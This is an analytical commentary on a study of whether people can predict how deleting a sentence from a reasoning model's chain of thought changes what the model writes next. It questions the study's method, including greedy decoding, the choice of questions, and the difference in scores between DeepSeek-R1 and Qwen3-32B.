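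Levy and colleagues conclude that people fundamentally misread how models use their reasoning. But their test measures both how information passes from step to step and how sensitive the model is to wording. Deleting Sentence C, which contains no facts about James, changed what the model wrote next, but the model would very likely still have reached 540 meters. The researchers used only problems that the models always solved, and they measured changes in the next sentence, not in the answer.

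Other questions show the same mixture. In one, deleting "Okay, let's see" from the start of the reasoning removed a later "Wait, is that right?", an effect nobody could predict from what the sentences mean. Another question is fairer to readers. The model writes that Charleston has 4 times 20 sheep, and the sentence that influenced this step is "Seattle has 20 sheep." Most people instead chose the sentence that gives the ratio between the two cities. Deleting that sentence changed nothing because the reasoning repeats the ratio just before the calculation.

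The method may also exaggerate small effects. The software always picks the most likely token, so if two ways to begin a sentence have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny change can alter which one it picks. Comparing the probabilities, as Macar and colleagues did for whole outcomes, would distinguish small effects from large ones.

Scores also differed between models. People were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. Each model had roughly 25 questions, so the choice of questions could explain some of this difference.

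The low scores are good evidence that people can't predict the immediate effect of deleting a sentence, which matters to anyone who tidies a model's reasoning. They are weaker evidence that people misunderstand how the model gets from the question to the answer. To test that, researchers would need to change a number or a step, ask people to predict the final answer, and then run the model.

This also explains how people can be so good at finding errors with an interactive diagram and so bad at predicting the effect of deleting sentences. A student can find a wrong calculation using only the problem and some arithmetic, but they can't predict the effect of an edit without also knowing how the model responds to its own text.
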